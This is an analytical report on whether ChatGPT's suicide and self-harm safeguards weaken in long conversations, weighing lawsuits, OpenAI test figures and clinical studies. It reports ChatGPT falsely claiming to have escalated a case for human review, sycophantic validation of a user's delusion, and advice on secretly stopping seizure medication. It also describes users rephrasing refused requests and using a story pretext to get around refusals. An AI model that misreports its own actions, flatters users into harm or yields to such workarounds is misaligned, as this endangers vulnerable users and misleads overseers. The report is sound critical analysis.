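For another test in the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI used more typical conversations. It took anonymized conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and used an automatic grader to look for violations. It estimated that 99.9973% of all replies would comply with its self-harm policy, which leaves 27 violations per million replies.

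OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thinking. If all 27 violations were replies to such messages, about 5% of those messages would have received an unsafe reply. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different times and groups of users, and some violations may have nothing to do with suicide. It also leaves out the other safeguards, which OpenAI expects to stop some bad replies.

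OpenAI could turn this method into a replay test by removing part of each history before generating the last reply. Sorting the conversations by length would be a simpler but weaker check. The card gives only one self-harm figure for conversations of all lengths.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that new training had improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. It didn't give the starting rate, and the claim can be read in three ways. If the rate of safe responses rose to one and a half times its earlier level, it started at no more than 67%. If it rose by 50 percentage points, it started at no more than 50%. If failures fell by half, the starting rate could have been high. On the first two readings, the model had been failing in at least a third of these admittedly difficult conversations, seven months after OpenAI had announced reliability of over 95%.

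Both claims may be true, because they concern different tests. In the May scenarios, an earlier part of the conversation changes the meaning of a later request, so a model fails if it overlooks the earlier part. Training a model to use the conversation history would fix this failure, but it might not help a model that behaves less safely because of a long history.

OpenAI kept working on detecting warning signs that had been missed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also tested the model with "safety context", which brings together warning signs from separate conversations.

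### What the companies changed

When the Raines sued, ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks during very long sessions. A break may reduce how intensely someone uses the chatbot, and may help a person who hasn't slept. But a user who returns an hour later can continue in the same thread, with all its earlier messages. If those messages have weakened the safeguard, the break won't restore it.

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages to different models, a plan it had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system chooses a model for each message and switches only temporarily. This could protect users if the system recognizes the dangerous message and the second model handles long histories better. But because replies in one thread may come from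 several models, anyone looking for an effect of conversation length in later chat logs would need to know which model wrote each reply.

Parental controls followed the same month and include safety notifications to parents. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, who could also receive notifications. These features address the complaint in several suits that nobody outside the conversation learned of the danger. ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026. The Astra card describes further protections for users under 18, including encouragement to take breaks and training that discourages the model from presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships.

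Two other changes were more drastic. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model named in most of the suits described above, from ChatGPT in February 2026. This protects ChatGPT users from any fault specific to GPT-4o, but outsiders can no longer rerun old conversations with it there. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in late 2025. The ban applies to chats of any length, so it doesn't show whether the company thought long ones were riskier.

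A change made after a lawsuit can show what the earlier product lacked, as Character.AI's helpline pop-up did. A pop-up triggered by keywords is simple enough that the company could probably have built it sooner. But companies also change products because of bad publicity, regulatory pressure or better technology. The change alone doesn't show that the missing feature would have prevented a death, and it is even weaker evidence that the old safeguards got worse as conversations grew longer.

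OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm became 65% less common in actual use between the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of GPT-5. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o on difficult cases. If these estimates are roughly right, many of the earlier failures were avoidable, and OpenAI needed about seven weeks to make GPT-5 much safer. Neither figure separates long conversations from short ones.

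## How does legal advocacy shape what the record shows?

Plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote, just as OpenAI chooses which of its test results to publish. A reader therefore needs to know how far to trust any one plaintiff's record before asking whether the people who sue are typical of heavy users. Outsiders have gone through enormous chat logs in the cases of Allan Brooks and Bowen Wan. Their findings mostly support the lawyers' account of how ChatGPT behaved, but do not establish that it behaved worse as the conversations grew longer.

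### What a complaint is written to do

Lawyers write a complaint to support particular legal claims, so they look for messages that fit those claims. In four of the first eight cases against OpenAI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, the lawyers allege a violation of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. They need replies that sound like encouragement, and a helpline message is of no use to them. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that Wan's parents accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. Their lawyers therefore have reason to quote replies in which ChatGPT sounds like a doctor. Zane Shamblin's lawyers blame the upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). They could best illustrate that claim with good replies from before the upgrade and bad ones from after it.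 Two law firms making different claims could quote almost entirely different messages from the same log.

Lawyers also write for the public. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced seven suits in one press release and, in its headline, accused ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach".

Some allegations come from a chat log. Lawyers make others "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes them but has no first-hand knowledge. A family may have the user's chats but seldom has the company's internal messages or test results, so allegations about what executives knew tend to be of this second kind, even when the lawyers don't label them that way. Discovery could prove them right or wrong. A complaint also contains argument. "This tragedy was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case," the Raines' lawyers wrote, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Did ChatGPT play role in California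 teenager's suicide?* (2025). This claim about how OpenAI designed its product can't be proved or disproved from Adam's chat log.

Lawyers can allege more than a chat log shows, even when they base the allegation on the log. Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI over advice ChatGPT had given him about drugs. Their complaint reproduces dated screenshots. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* describes two of them, from December 2024 and May 2025. The dates strengthen the evidence because OpenAI can check them against its own records. But the lawyers also argue that ChatGPT's answers became increasingly specific. Two screenshots five months apart are weak evidence for that, and any such change could reflect more specific questions, which usually get more specific answers.

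The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT made one dangerous suggestion "unprompted," according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Readers would need the preceding messages to judge whether that word is fair. Mathias Habib's lawyers also used "unprompted" about a conversation that, by his family's account, began with his own question.

OpenAI is just as selective. In the Raine case, it counted the times ChatGPT said to seek help, but not the disclosures after which ChatGPT didn't say so. When reporters asked about Nelson, OpenAI replied that he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports. It has made a similar point about Brooks, Wan and Alice Carrier. The version matters to people who use ChatGPT today, but pointing it out doesn't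 dispute the quoted messages or supply any missing ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

### How selection can create or hide a trend

An invented log about a harmless subject shows how much depends on which messages are selected. Suppose a hiking chatbot is meant to tell anyone planning a walk to check the weather forecast. Over three months, a user named Tom asks it for ten walks, all in one thread.

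| Date | Position in thread | What Tom asked for | Did the reply mention the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 1 | a coastal walk | yes |
| March 19 | 20 | a walk to a waterfall | no |
| April 2 | 45 | a forest walk | yes |
| April 11 | 70 | a walk with his niece | yes |
| April 25 | 110 | a hill walk | no |
| May 3 | 150 | a ridge walk | yes |
| May 9 | 190 | a walk around a lake | no |
| May 15 | 240 | a moorland walk, and whether to check the forecast | yes |
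| May 22 | 290 | a riverside walk | yes |
| May 30 | 330 | a hill walk, with nothing about the weather this time | no |

The chatbot mentioned the forecast in three of its first five replies and three of its last five, so there is no sign of decline. But Tom's lawyer could make the safeguard seem to have collapsed by accurately quoting and dating only the replies of March 4 and May 30. The company's lawyer could make it seem to have improved by doing the same with the replies of March 19 and May 22.

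On the day he died, Alex Taylor, a man with serious mental illness, told ChatGPT that he planned violence. Its first replies seemed to encourage his anger, and it only later tried to calm him and urge him to get help, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*. Quoting only the beginning or only the end of this exchange could support opposite stories, and either would mislead readers about what happened.

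The choice of what to count can have the same effect. In Tom's log, replies without a forecast reminder doubled between March and May, from one to two, while replies with a reminder tripled, from one to three. Both counts rose mainly because Tom asked for more walks, and the share of replies without a reminder fell from 50% to 40%. Either side could still publicize the count that favors it. The totals published in the Raine case could be misread in the same way.

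Between these requests, Tom and the chatbot exchanged some 300 messages about boots, trains and sandwiches. An excerpt that leaves them out makes Tom look obsessed with walking. A reader who sees ten exchanges in a row also can't tell whether the last one followed 18 messages or 329, which could conceal a real effect of conversation length. If the chatbot had answered well up to message 200 and badly after that, the excerpt would show a few good replies followed by a few bad ones, but not how much text came before the change.

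Leaving out the user's own messages can be worse. On May 30 Tom asked the chatbot not to mention the weather, and a reader who didn't see that request would take the reply for a lapse rather than obedience. Obeying may still be wrong, as when ChatGPT dropped a sound suggestion about crisis lines because Carrier objected. On May 15 Tom raised the forecast himself, so the company would deserve little credit for the reply, but a reader who saw only the reply wouldn't know that. Excluding those two exchanges, the chatbot mentioned the forecast in three of its first five replies and two of its last three.

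### Many complaints, few authors

Similar complaints against OpenAI are weaker evidence of a fault than the same number of independent accounts would be, because one group of lawyers filed many of them. Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen in California before they added four more in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They brought at least eleven of the thirteen cases compared earlier. They worked on the Raine suit with Edelson, a Chicago firm, and on the Nelson suit with a Yale Law School clinic, as Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* notes. Other firms brought some of the suits. Hagens Berman filed one over a murder-suicide, and Wan's parents hired the Schenk Law Firm.

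ChatGPT's conversations with Shamblin and Joshua Enneking were separate events, and sharing lawyers doesn't make either log less real. But the complaints also share a legal theory and a vocabulary, and the lawyers probably used similar criteria to choose which messages to quote. If a firm reads ten logs of 1,000 replies each and quotes the ten worst replies from each, the ten complaints will look alarming and very similar whether 2% or 50% of the replies were bad.

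Because the eight states' suits share lawyers and contain identical passages, they amount to roughly one account of how ChatGPT behaves. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the states treat ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as signs that OpenAI wanted to make users dependent, and that this closely resembles earlier claims against social media companies. The theory may be right about both products, but a lawyer who already has it in mind will tend to notice the messages that fit it.

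### Allan Brooks: a million words

Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. His log contains more than a million words over 300 hours, according to Nolan. The New York Times, which covered his case before he sued, reported that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free of the delusion. It also reported that the episode lasted about three weeks, which would mean around 14 hours of chatting a day. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, says the exchanges lasted roughly a month, which would mean about ten hours a day.

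Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the newspaper that the model was straining to agree with Brooks. Adler read the whole log with Brooks's permission and tried to measure this agreement by running part of the log through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT researchers and released publicly. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in that part as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special.

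*ChatGPT Delusions*, a secondhand and not very reliable account from All Global News, reports that these percentages come from 200 messages. If Adler drew the messages at random, the true figure for agreement is probably within about five percentage points of his. If he took them from one stretch of the log, his percentages could be far off for the rest.

The percentages support the claim that ChatGPT constantly validated what Brooks told it. Like OpenAI's test scores, they are averages, so they do not show whether its behavior got worse as the conversation went on. They also need a comparison, since a chatbot helping someone with a recipe may agree with nearly everything too. Research on pooled logs, such as that described in Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, is better suited to measuring how much agreement is normal.

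Adler found that when Brooks realized he had been misled and demanded that ChatGPT report itself, it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now." It later claimed that the case had been marked for human review. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but the claims were convincing enough that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. This makes the allegation in Enneking's case, that ChatGPT falsely promised to alert the police, considerably easier to believe. The length of the conversation may not explain such a promise, though, because a model could also invent a reporting system in its first reply.

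OpenAI's human support staff failed Brooks. Adler also found that he had written to them repeatedly, describing the harm to him in detail, and received generic advice about things like personalization settings.

Brooks's lawyers describe nearly two years of ordinary use before ChatGPT changed, but these readings narrow the complaint to the few weeks of the delusion, so the long history may have contributed little. It matters more whether those weeks made up one thread. Nolan writes of a single conversation and Landymore of exchanges, and neither says how many threads there were. Adler thinks length is part of the problem, since he wants chatbots to nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. But he bases this recommendation on OpenAI's own admission as well as this log, and the published results don't compare ChatGPT's early and late replies.

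The timing of the readings also limits how far they can confirm the complaint. Adler and the Times published before Brooks sued in November 2025, so his lawyers could draw on their work. Where the complaint matches the readings, the lawyers may have repeated them.

### Bowen Wan: 270,000 messages

Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on October 27. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their complaint alleges that GPT-4o drew up a day-by-day plan to take her off her seizure medication in about 25 days and urged her to hide it from her doctors. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her case therefore concerns medical advice and is not direct evidence of how chatbots answer suicidal messages. OpenAI called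 the situation heartbreaking but had not yet answered in court when the suit was reported.

The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). At five seconds a message, one person would need 375 hours to read them all, so the reporters probably relied partly on searches and may have missed messages they didn't think to search for.

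The total of 270,000 messages allows a rough check on the lawyers' claim that by 2025 Wan was sending more than 1,500 messages a week. At that rate, she would have sent about 87,000 between January 2025 and her last message on February 11, 2026. If half of the total were hers, that leaves 48,000 for 2023 and 2024, or up to about 460 a week. The two figures are consistent and suggest that her use grew sharply, but they don't show how she divided her messages among threads.

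The newspaper also counted at least 158 occasions when Wan expressed concern about the plan or its effects. If all of them fell within the 25 days, she raised concerns about six times a day. Mint follows this count with ChatGPT's assurance that she was "absolutely not to worry", and a reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT dismissed all 158 concerns this way. Realtid's Swedish report *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026) makes clear that ChatGPT gave that answer on one occasion, though it may have given similar answers on the others. A tally of ChatGPT's answers by date would show whether its advice got worse as she reported more symptoms, but the news accounts of the review give only the total number of concerns.

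The Times review adds two points to what the lawyers allege about her last months. In the complaint, Wan's thoughts about changing her medication begin in November 2025, when Amazon told her it would lay her off. The Times found that ChatGPT had come between her and her doctors before the final plan, beginning when she asked about newly prescribed antidepressants, according to Business Today. It later helped her write to her epilepsy specialist and interpret his replies. If it was already undermining his advice by then, the failure began before the last part of a very long chat history. The reporters also learned something the chat logs could not have shown when they interviewed the specialist, who said he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

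None of the reported findings contradicts the complaint. But the Times has a conflict of interest, because it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. That is a good reason to want its counting method published, but not to dismiss the count.

### What makes an excerpt more credible

A timestamp lets the other side find a message and check it. To help show whether a conversation's length affected the safeguards, an excerpt must also give the message's position in the thread and the version of the model that replied. Carrier's lawyers give the time of her last exchange to the minute but not its position in the thread.

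The messages around a quoted reply are most useful when the person quoting it has not chosen how many to include. If lawyers printed the ten messages before and after every disputed reply, they would sometimes have to include messages that hurt their case. Readers could then see whether the chatbot made a suggestion unprompted and whether a helpline appeared two messages later.

A count needs a rule that someone else could apply to the same log and get nearly the same result. A figure like "expressed concern 158 times" depends on whether three anxious messages in a row count once or three times, and whether a question about a headache counts at all. Two people could score the log separately and publish how often they agreed. The clinicians who scored replies for OpenAI disagreed about a quarter of the time, so small differences between monthly counts would mean little.

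The best protection is for both sides to have the whole log. The copyright litigation offers a precedent. OpenAI had agreed to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs, then proposed to search them and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. A magistrate judge rejected the proposal, and a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the magistrate judge found the other conversations were also relevant to OpenAI's defense. In a suit over a suicide, safe replies and ordinary chat could be relevant in the same way.

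Even with full access, the parties can still disagree about the evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organizations have since accused OpenAI of deleting logs, but no court is known to have upheld that accusation. OpenAI claims that the Times manipulated evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*.

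The public also gains little from logs that only the parties may read. A protective order in the copyright case bars recipients from disclosing the logs without permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. But the two sides could agree to publish a list of crisis disclosures and types of reply, like the one that could be made from Adam's log, without revealing any of the conversation's text.

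## Can a set of lawsuits show that longer conversations are more dangerous?

The lawsuits would not show that longer conversations are more dangerous even if every quotation in the complaints were accurate and the lawyers had left nothing out. The plaintiffs are people who came to harm, or their families, so if most of them describe very long conversations, that tells us what share of harmed users talked at length. That share could be high just because long conversations are common, in the same way that most drivers who crash are sober because most drivers are sober. Judging the danger requires knowing what share of people who have long conversations come to harm, which can be a very different number.

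### Two probabilities

Call someone a long talker if one of their threads has passed 500 messages (the cut-off is arbitrary), and consider only people who make crisis disclosures, since nobody else needs a crisis response. The lawsuits could at best supply the first of these two conditional probabilities, but the question is about the second:

P(long talker | harmed)

P(harmed | long talker)

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for getting from one to the other, connects them:

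P(harmed | long talker) = P(long talker | harmed) × P(harmed) ÷ P(long talker)

The lawsuits don't give the last two terms. P(harmed) is the share of all these users who come to harm, and P(long talker) is the share who talk at length. Calculating either share requires the total number of comparable users, harmed and unharmed.

Comparing long talkers with short talkers requires only one of the missing terms, because P(harmed) cancels out:

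P(harmed | long) ÷ P(harmed | short) = [P(long | harmed) ÷ P(short | harmed)] × [P(short) ÷ P(long)]

If 80% of harmed users were long talkers, the first bracket would equal 4, and the answer would depend entirely on how common long talkers are among suicidal users in general.

| Long talkers among all comparable users | Risk to long talkers compared with short talkers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36 times as high |
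| 50% | 4 times as high |
| 80% | the same |
| 90% | less than half as high |

The 80% alone doesn't show which row is true. It is also an invented figure, because none of the thirteen OpenAI cases compared earlier comes with a count of the messages in a thread. Even with those counts, the suits would give only the share of long talkers among harmed users who sued, which is higher than the share among all harmed users if long talkers are more likely to sue.

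### When every reply carries the same risk

There is good reason to think longer conversations are more dangerous. Suppose every crisis disclosure has a 2% chance of a bad reply, however long the chat. If the replies are independent, a user who makes *n* disclosures has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of at least one bad reply. Suppose also that lawyers take a case only if they can quote ten bad replies.

| | Disclosures | Bad replies on average | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
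|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 5 | 0.1 | about 10% | none |
| Heavy user | 200 | 4 | about 98% | about 0.7% |

Light users can never sue because they make fewer than ten disclosures, while about seven in a thousand heavy users can. All the plaintiffs would therefore be heavy users, even though the chatbot answers the two-hundredth disclosure as safely as the first.

A lawyer who honestly counted every reply in their logs would also overestimate how often the chatbot fails. A log with ten or more bad replies out of 200 has a failure rate of at least 5%, more than double the true rate.

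No real firm applies a rule of ten, and Mathias Habib's family sued over what his father called a few conversations. But lawyers need enough material to persuade a judge, and hundreds of disclosures give them far more to choose from. Alice Carrier's lawyers count about 41 disclosures and quote at least three replies that they consider unsafe. If the rate of bad replies stayed constant at 2%, about one person in twenty with 41 disclosures would receive three or more. Her log would be unusual on that assumption, but not unusual enough to rule it out, especially since unusual logs are more likely to reach a lawyer.

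The final reply in these logs is also selected, because it is the one that harm followed. Suppose again that 2% of replies are bad throughout, and that harm is ten times as likely to follow a bad reply as a safe one. About 17% of the logs that end in harm would then end with a bad reply, more than eight times the underlying rate, even though conversation length would have no effect on how often bad replies occur. A terrible final exchange is therefore weak evidence that the replies had been getting worse.

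Before a case reaches court, a family also has to find the chat log and decide to sue, and they are more likely to notice a long log than a single exchange. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents learned that she had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry only months later, after her best friend asked to see her laptop. The log runs to nearly 1,800 pages, yet it might never have been found if the friend hadn't looked. Her parents chose not to sue, so her case isn't among the lawsuits.

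Journalists can also filter the cases they report. In an October 2026 report, The Wall Street Journal counted at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to extended ChatGPT conversations the year before, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. This count can't show that extended conversations are more dangerous than brief ones, because it would exclude any death after a brief chat.

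### Distress can lengthen a conversation

Even if complete logs showed that replies got worse over time, there would be several possible causes besides length. For example, people may talk longer because they are already in trouble. Someone who can't sleep and has stopped seeing friends has more time to talk to a chatbot, and would be at greater risk even without one.

To tell whether heavier use causes distress or distress causes heavier use, researchers need to know how distressed people were before their use increased. Better still, they could limit use for a randomly chosen group and see whether that group fares better than the others.

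The best-known trial comes close to this but doesn't randomize the amount of use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The team, which included OpenAI employees, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores.

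But the participants decided for themselves how long to talk. A man whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and also used the chatbot more, and his answers from before the breakdown couldn't show this. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

Use was also light, with participants averaging 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaging under 28. The Raines' lawyers put Adam's use in March 2025 at 3.7 hours a day, about eight times the heaviest participant's average. So the trial is modest evidence that more use goes with worse outcomes among ordinary users, weak evidence that more use causes them, and almost no evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

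*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an earlier study of people who already used companion chatbots, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to chatbots because they had few friends.

Many clinicians believe that risk builds up over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis, and cites surveys that link heavier use to worse mental health. Distress may well lengthen the conversations, which then deepen the distress. But a person becoming ill for other reasons would also drift over days or weeks while talking to a chatbot.

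Even a perfect trial of daily use would measure effects on people, not on the chatbot's replies. The remaining rival explanations concern the replies.

### Later disclosures may be harder to answer

People in a deepening crisis often write more alarming messages. Suppose a chatbot gives bad replies to 1% of mild disclosures and 10% of severe ones, however long the conversation has run. If 90 of a user's first 100 disclosures are mild and 10 are severe, about 2% of the replies will be bad. If 10 of the last 100 are mild and 90 are severe, about 9% will be. The failure rate rises almost fivefold even though the length of the conversation has no effect on the chatbot's replies.

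One remedy is to have clinicians rate the severity of each disclosure without telling them where in the conversation it came, and then compare replies to equally severe messages. But severity often depends on what came before. For example, "I'm ready now" could be about going to dinner or about dying. Raters who see only the message may rate it as mild, while those who see the history know how long the conversation has been. Comparing only messages that are explicit on their own would partly solve this, but it would leave out indirect messages, which are probably harder for a chatbot to handle.

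### The product and the user's methods also change

Some users talk to a chatbot over so many months that the company changes the model or its instructions during that time, as the Raines' lawyers allege OpenAI did. Such a change could easily have a large effect. Digital Trends reports that in OpenAI's extended simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed the company's safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. A user who moved between two such models could see the rate of replies that violate those policies rise or fall by a factor of about 14 overnight.

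Separating the effect of a model update from the effect of length requires knowing the exact version that wrote each reply and comparing many users whose threads were of different lengths on the same day. If replies got worse on the same day for people ten messages into a thread and people 2,000 messages in, the update is the likely cause. If they got worse only for the second group, the update may have made the model worse at handling long threads, which would be a length effect in one version and not another. One user's log can hardly distinguish these cases, since a user has only one or a few active threads on any given day.

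Persistent users also learn which wordings work. Suppose someone keeps rephrasing a request that the chatbot should refuse, and each new wording has a 5% chance of getting through. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is about 64%. If the user then keeps using that wording, the chatbot refuses for a while in the log and complies from then on, just as it would if its safeguards had weakened during the conversation.

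To test whether the earlier conversation mattered, someone could send the successful wording as the first message in a new thread. If it works immediately, the earlier conversation was not necessary. If it works only after hundreds of other messages, something in that history mattered, though it might be one particular exchange rather than the number of messages. Investigators should also mark where each workaround, such as Adam Raine's claim to be writing a story, first appears in a log, and analyze the replies before that point separately.

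Several of these explanations could apply to the same person. A user in worsening distress may write more often, disclose more serious plans and try more wordings in the same month that the company updates the model. Adding more plaintiffs would not separate the effects of these changes, because they tend to happen together for other heavy users too.

### How many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide?

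The denominators come mainly from OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. In February 2026, it reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of that share. NPR combined the two figures in August 2026 to get more than 1.35 million people a week. This calculation assumes that the share stayed the same as the number of users changed, and OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially.

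Better figures for younger users may soon be available. Chakarian (2026) notes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI has released its first report on teenagers' use.

Dividing the number of lawsuits by 1.35 million doesn't measure anyone's risk. The coordinated San Francisco group had reached 33 cases by December 2026, which gives a ratio of about one in 41,000. But the 1.35 million are one week's users, many of whom will appear again the next week, while the 33 cases arose over a much longer period. Not all of the 33 concern suicide, and most people who receive a harmful reply presumably never sue.

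None of these estimates distinguishes long conversations from short ones, because they count users per week and individual messages, not threads. A user counted once in a week might have had one thread of 2,000 messages or 200 threads of ten. OpenAI designed the figures to show how common such conversations are and whether new training had reduced bad replies, and neither purpose required recording where in a thread a message appeared.

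A breakdown by length would also have to account for false flags, which accumulate in long threads. Suppose OpenAI's system wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. A thread of ten harmless messages then has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, but a thread of 1,000 has a 9.5% chance. Suicidal talk would appear to be almost a hundred times as common in the long threads even if no thread contained any. Clinicians could correct for this by checking a sample of flagged conversations from each range of lengths.

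The technical obstacles are real, but OpenAI could overcome them. It also has a legal reason not to hurry. A table showing the rate of unsafe replies at each point in a conversation would help every plaintiff if the rate rose as conversations went on, though it would be OpenAI's best defense if the rate didn't.

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of respondents use chatbots for emotional support, based on general-population surveys in Germany and the UK and samples of chatbot users in the United States. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, which surveyed students and members of the general public, found that negative experiences were uncommon. That result is biased in the opposite direction from the lawsuits, because people who have died or are in hospital don't fill in questionnaires.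 People can also find a chatbot helpful when it is doing them no good.

### Reports that didn't come through lawyers

Other collections of harmful cases are less selected than the lawsuits because people didn't need a lawyer to be included. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts that people submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-five came from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two raters with clinical experience coded each account.

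Intensive use appeared in 42 of the 185 accounts (22.7%). The threshold was high, requiring either use during most waking hours or repeated sessions that ran overnight or lasted at least eight hours. This is some reason to doubt that nearly everyone who comes to harm was chatting almost constantly, even if the lawsuits give that impression.

It is only a weak reason, though, because the raters could code only what people had chosen to mention. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about hours of use. Even so, the figure was higher in their accounts (31.1%) than in the users' own (14.7%), possibly because relatives reported more severe cases, or because a sleepless night at a screen strikes the person watching more than it strikes the user. If people left long hours of use out of many of the other 143 accounts, the true share could be far above 22.7%.

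The study also reports a median duration of use of 12 months among the 64 accounts that gave one. The researchers suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use, and mention the loss of safety in long contexts as one possible mechanism. But the median again describes how long people who came to harm had used chatbots, rather than how likely long-term users are to come to harm. ChatGPT had been public for almost three years when the survey opened, so 12 months might be ordinary for users who never came to harm.

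The dates in these accounts are relevant to the rival explanation about updates. Most of the 86 people who said when the harm began put it between April and September 2025. The researchers point to changes made to GPT-4o and ChatGPT's memory that April, but concede that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The survey's timing could also have contributed, since it opened in August 2025 and people tend to report recent events.

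Just over half of the accounts describe delusions, but only 11 mention suicidal thoughts and four describe a death by suicide, so the accounts can show very little about crisis responses. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early signal and warn against using them to estimate how common such harm is or to infer what causes it.

A Danish team searched a whole region's psychiatric records rather than relying on volunteers. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they screened the electronic records of nearly 54,000 patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences. Worsening delusions were the most common consequence, as *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* also reports, but the cases included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

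The Danish review found a similar number of patients, 32, who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. No one would learn of such people from lawsuits, so the review is a better guide to the range of outcomes, even though it describes far fewer conversations in detail.

It still doesn't show how many patients used a chatbot, because staff didn't routinely ask. Dividing 38 by the total of 54,000 patients gives 0.07%, which would be the risk to users only if every patient had used a chatbot and staff had recorded every harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, suspects that the cases found are the "tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the growth in mentions to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes.

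Medical records also usually lack the information needed to study conversation length. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published cases and commentary, notes in one entry that the intensity of exposure was "not systematically quantified". *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, recommends that clinicians ask which models patients use, how often and for what. If a hospital asked every patient, including those whose chatbot use had caused no trouble, it could compare heavy users with light ones, but it would still need the chat logs to know how long any conversation had been.

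### What medicine and the theory of litigation have learned

Malpractice claims present the same problem. In 1991, Localio and colleagues compared New York hospital records with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. Most of the claims they traced came from patients whose records the reviewers judged to show no negligent injury. Claims were therefore a poor guide to how often negligence happened and which patients it injured.

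Since the 1980s, researchers working with the American Society of Anesthesiologists have studied closed malpractice claims, meaning those that insurers have finished dealing with. In 1988 Caplan and colleagues examined 14 cases of sudden cardiac arrest in healthy patients under spinal anesthesia. Many of these patients had received enough sedation to appear comfortably asleep, which might have hidden the fact that they were not breathing well. The researchers could not calculate the risk, since insurers keep no files on operations that go smoothly, but anesthetists who read about the cases knew what to watch for.

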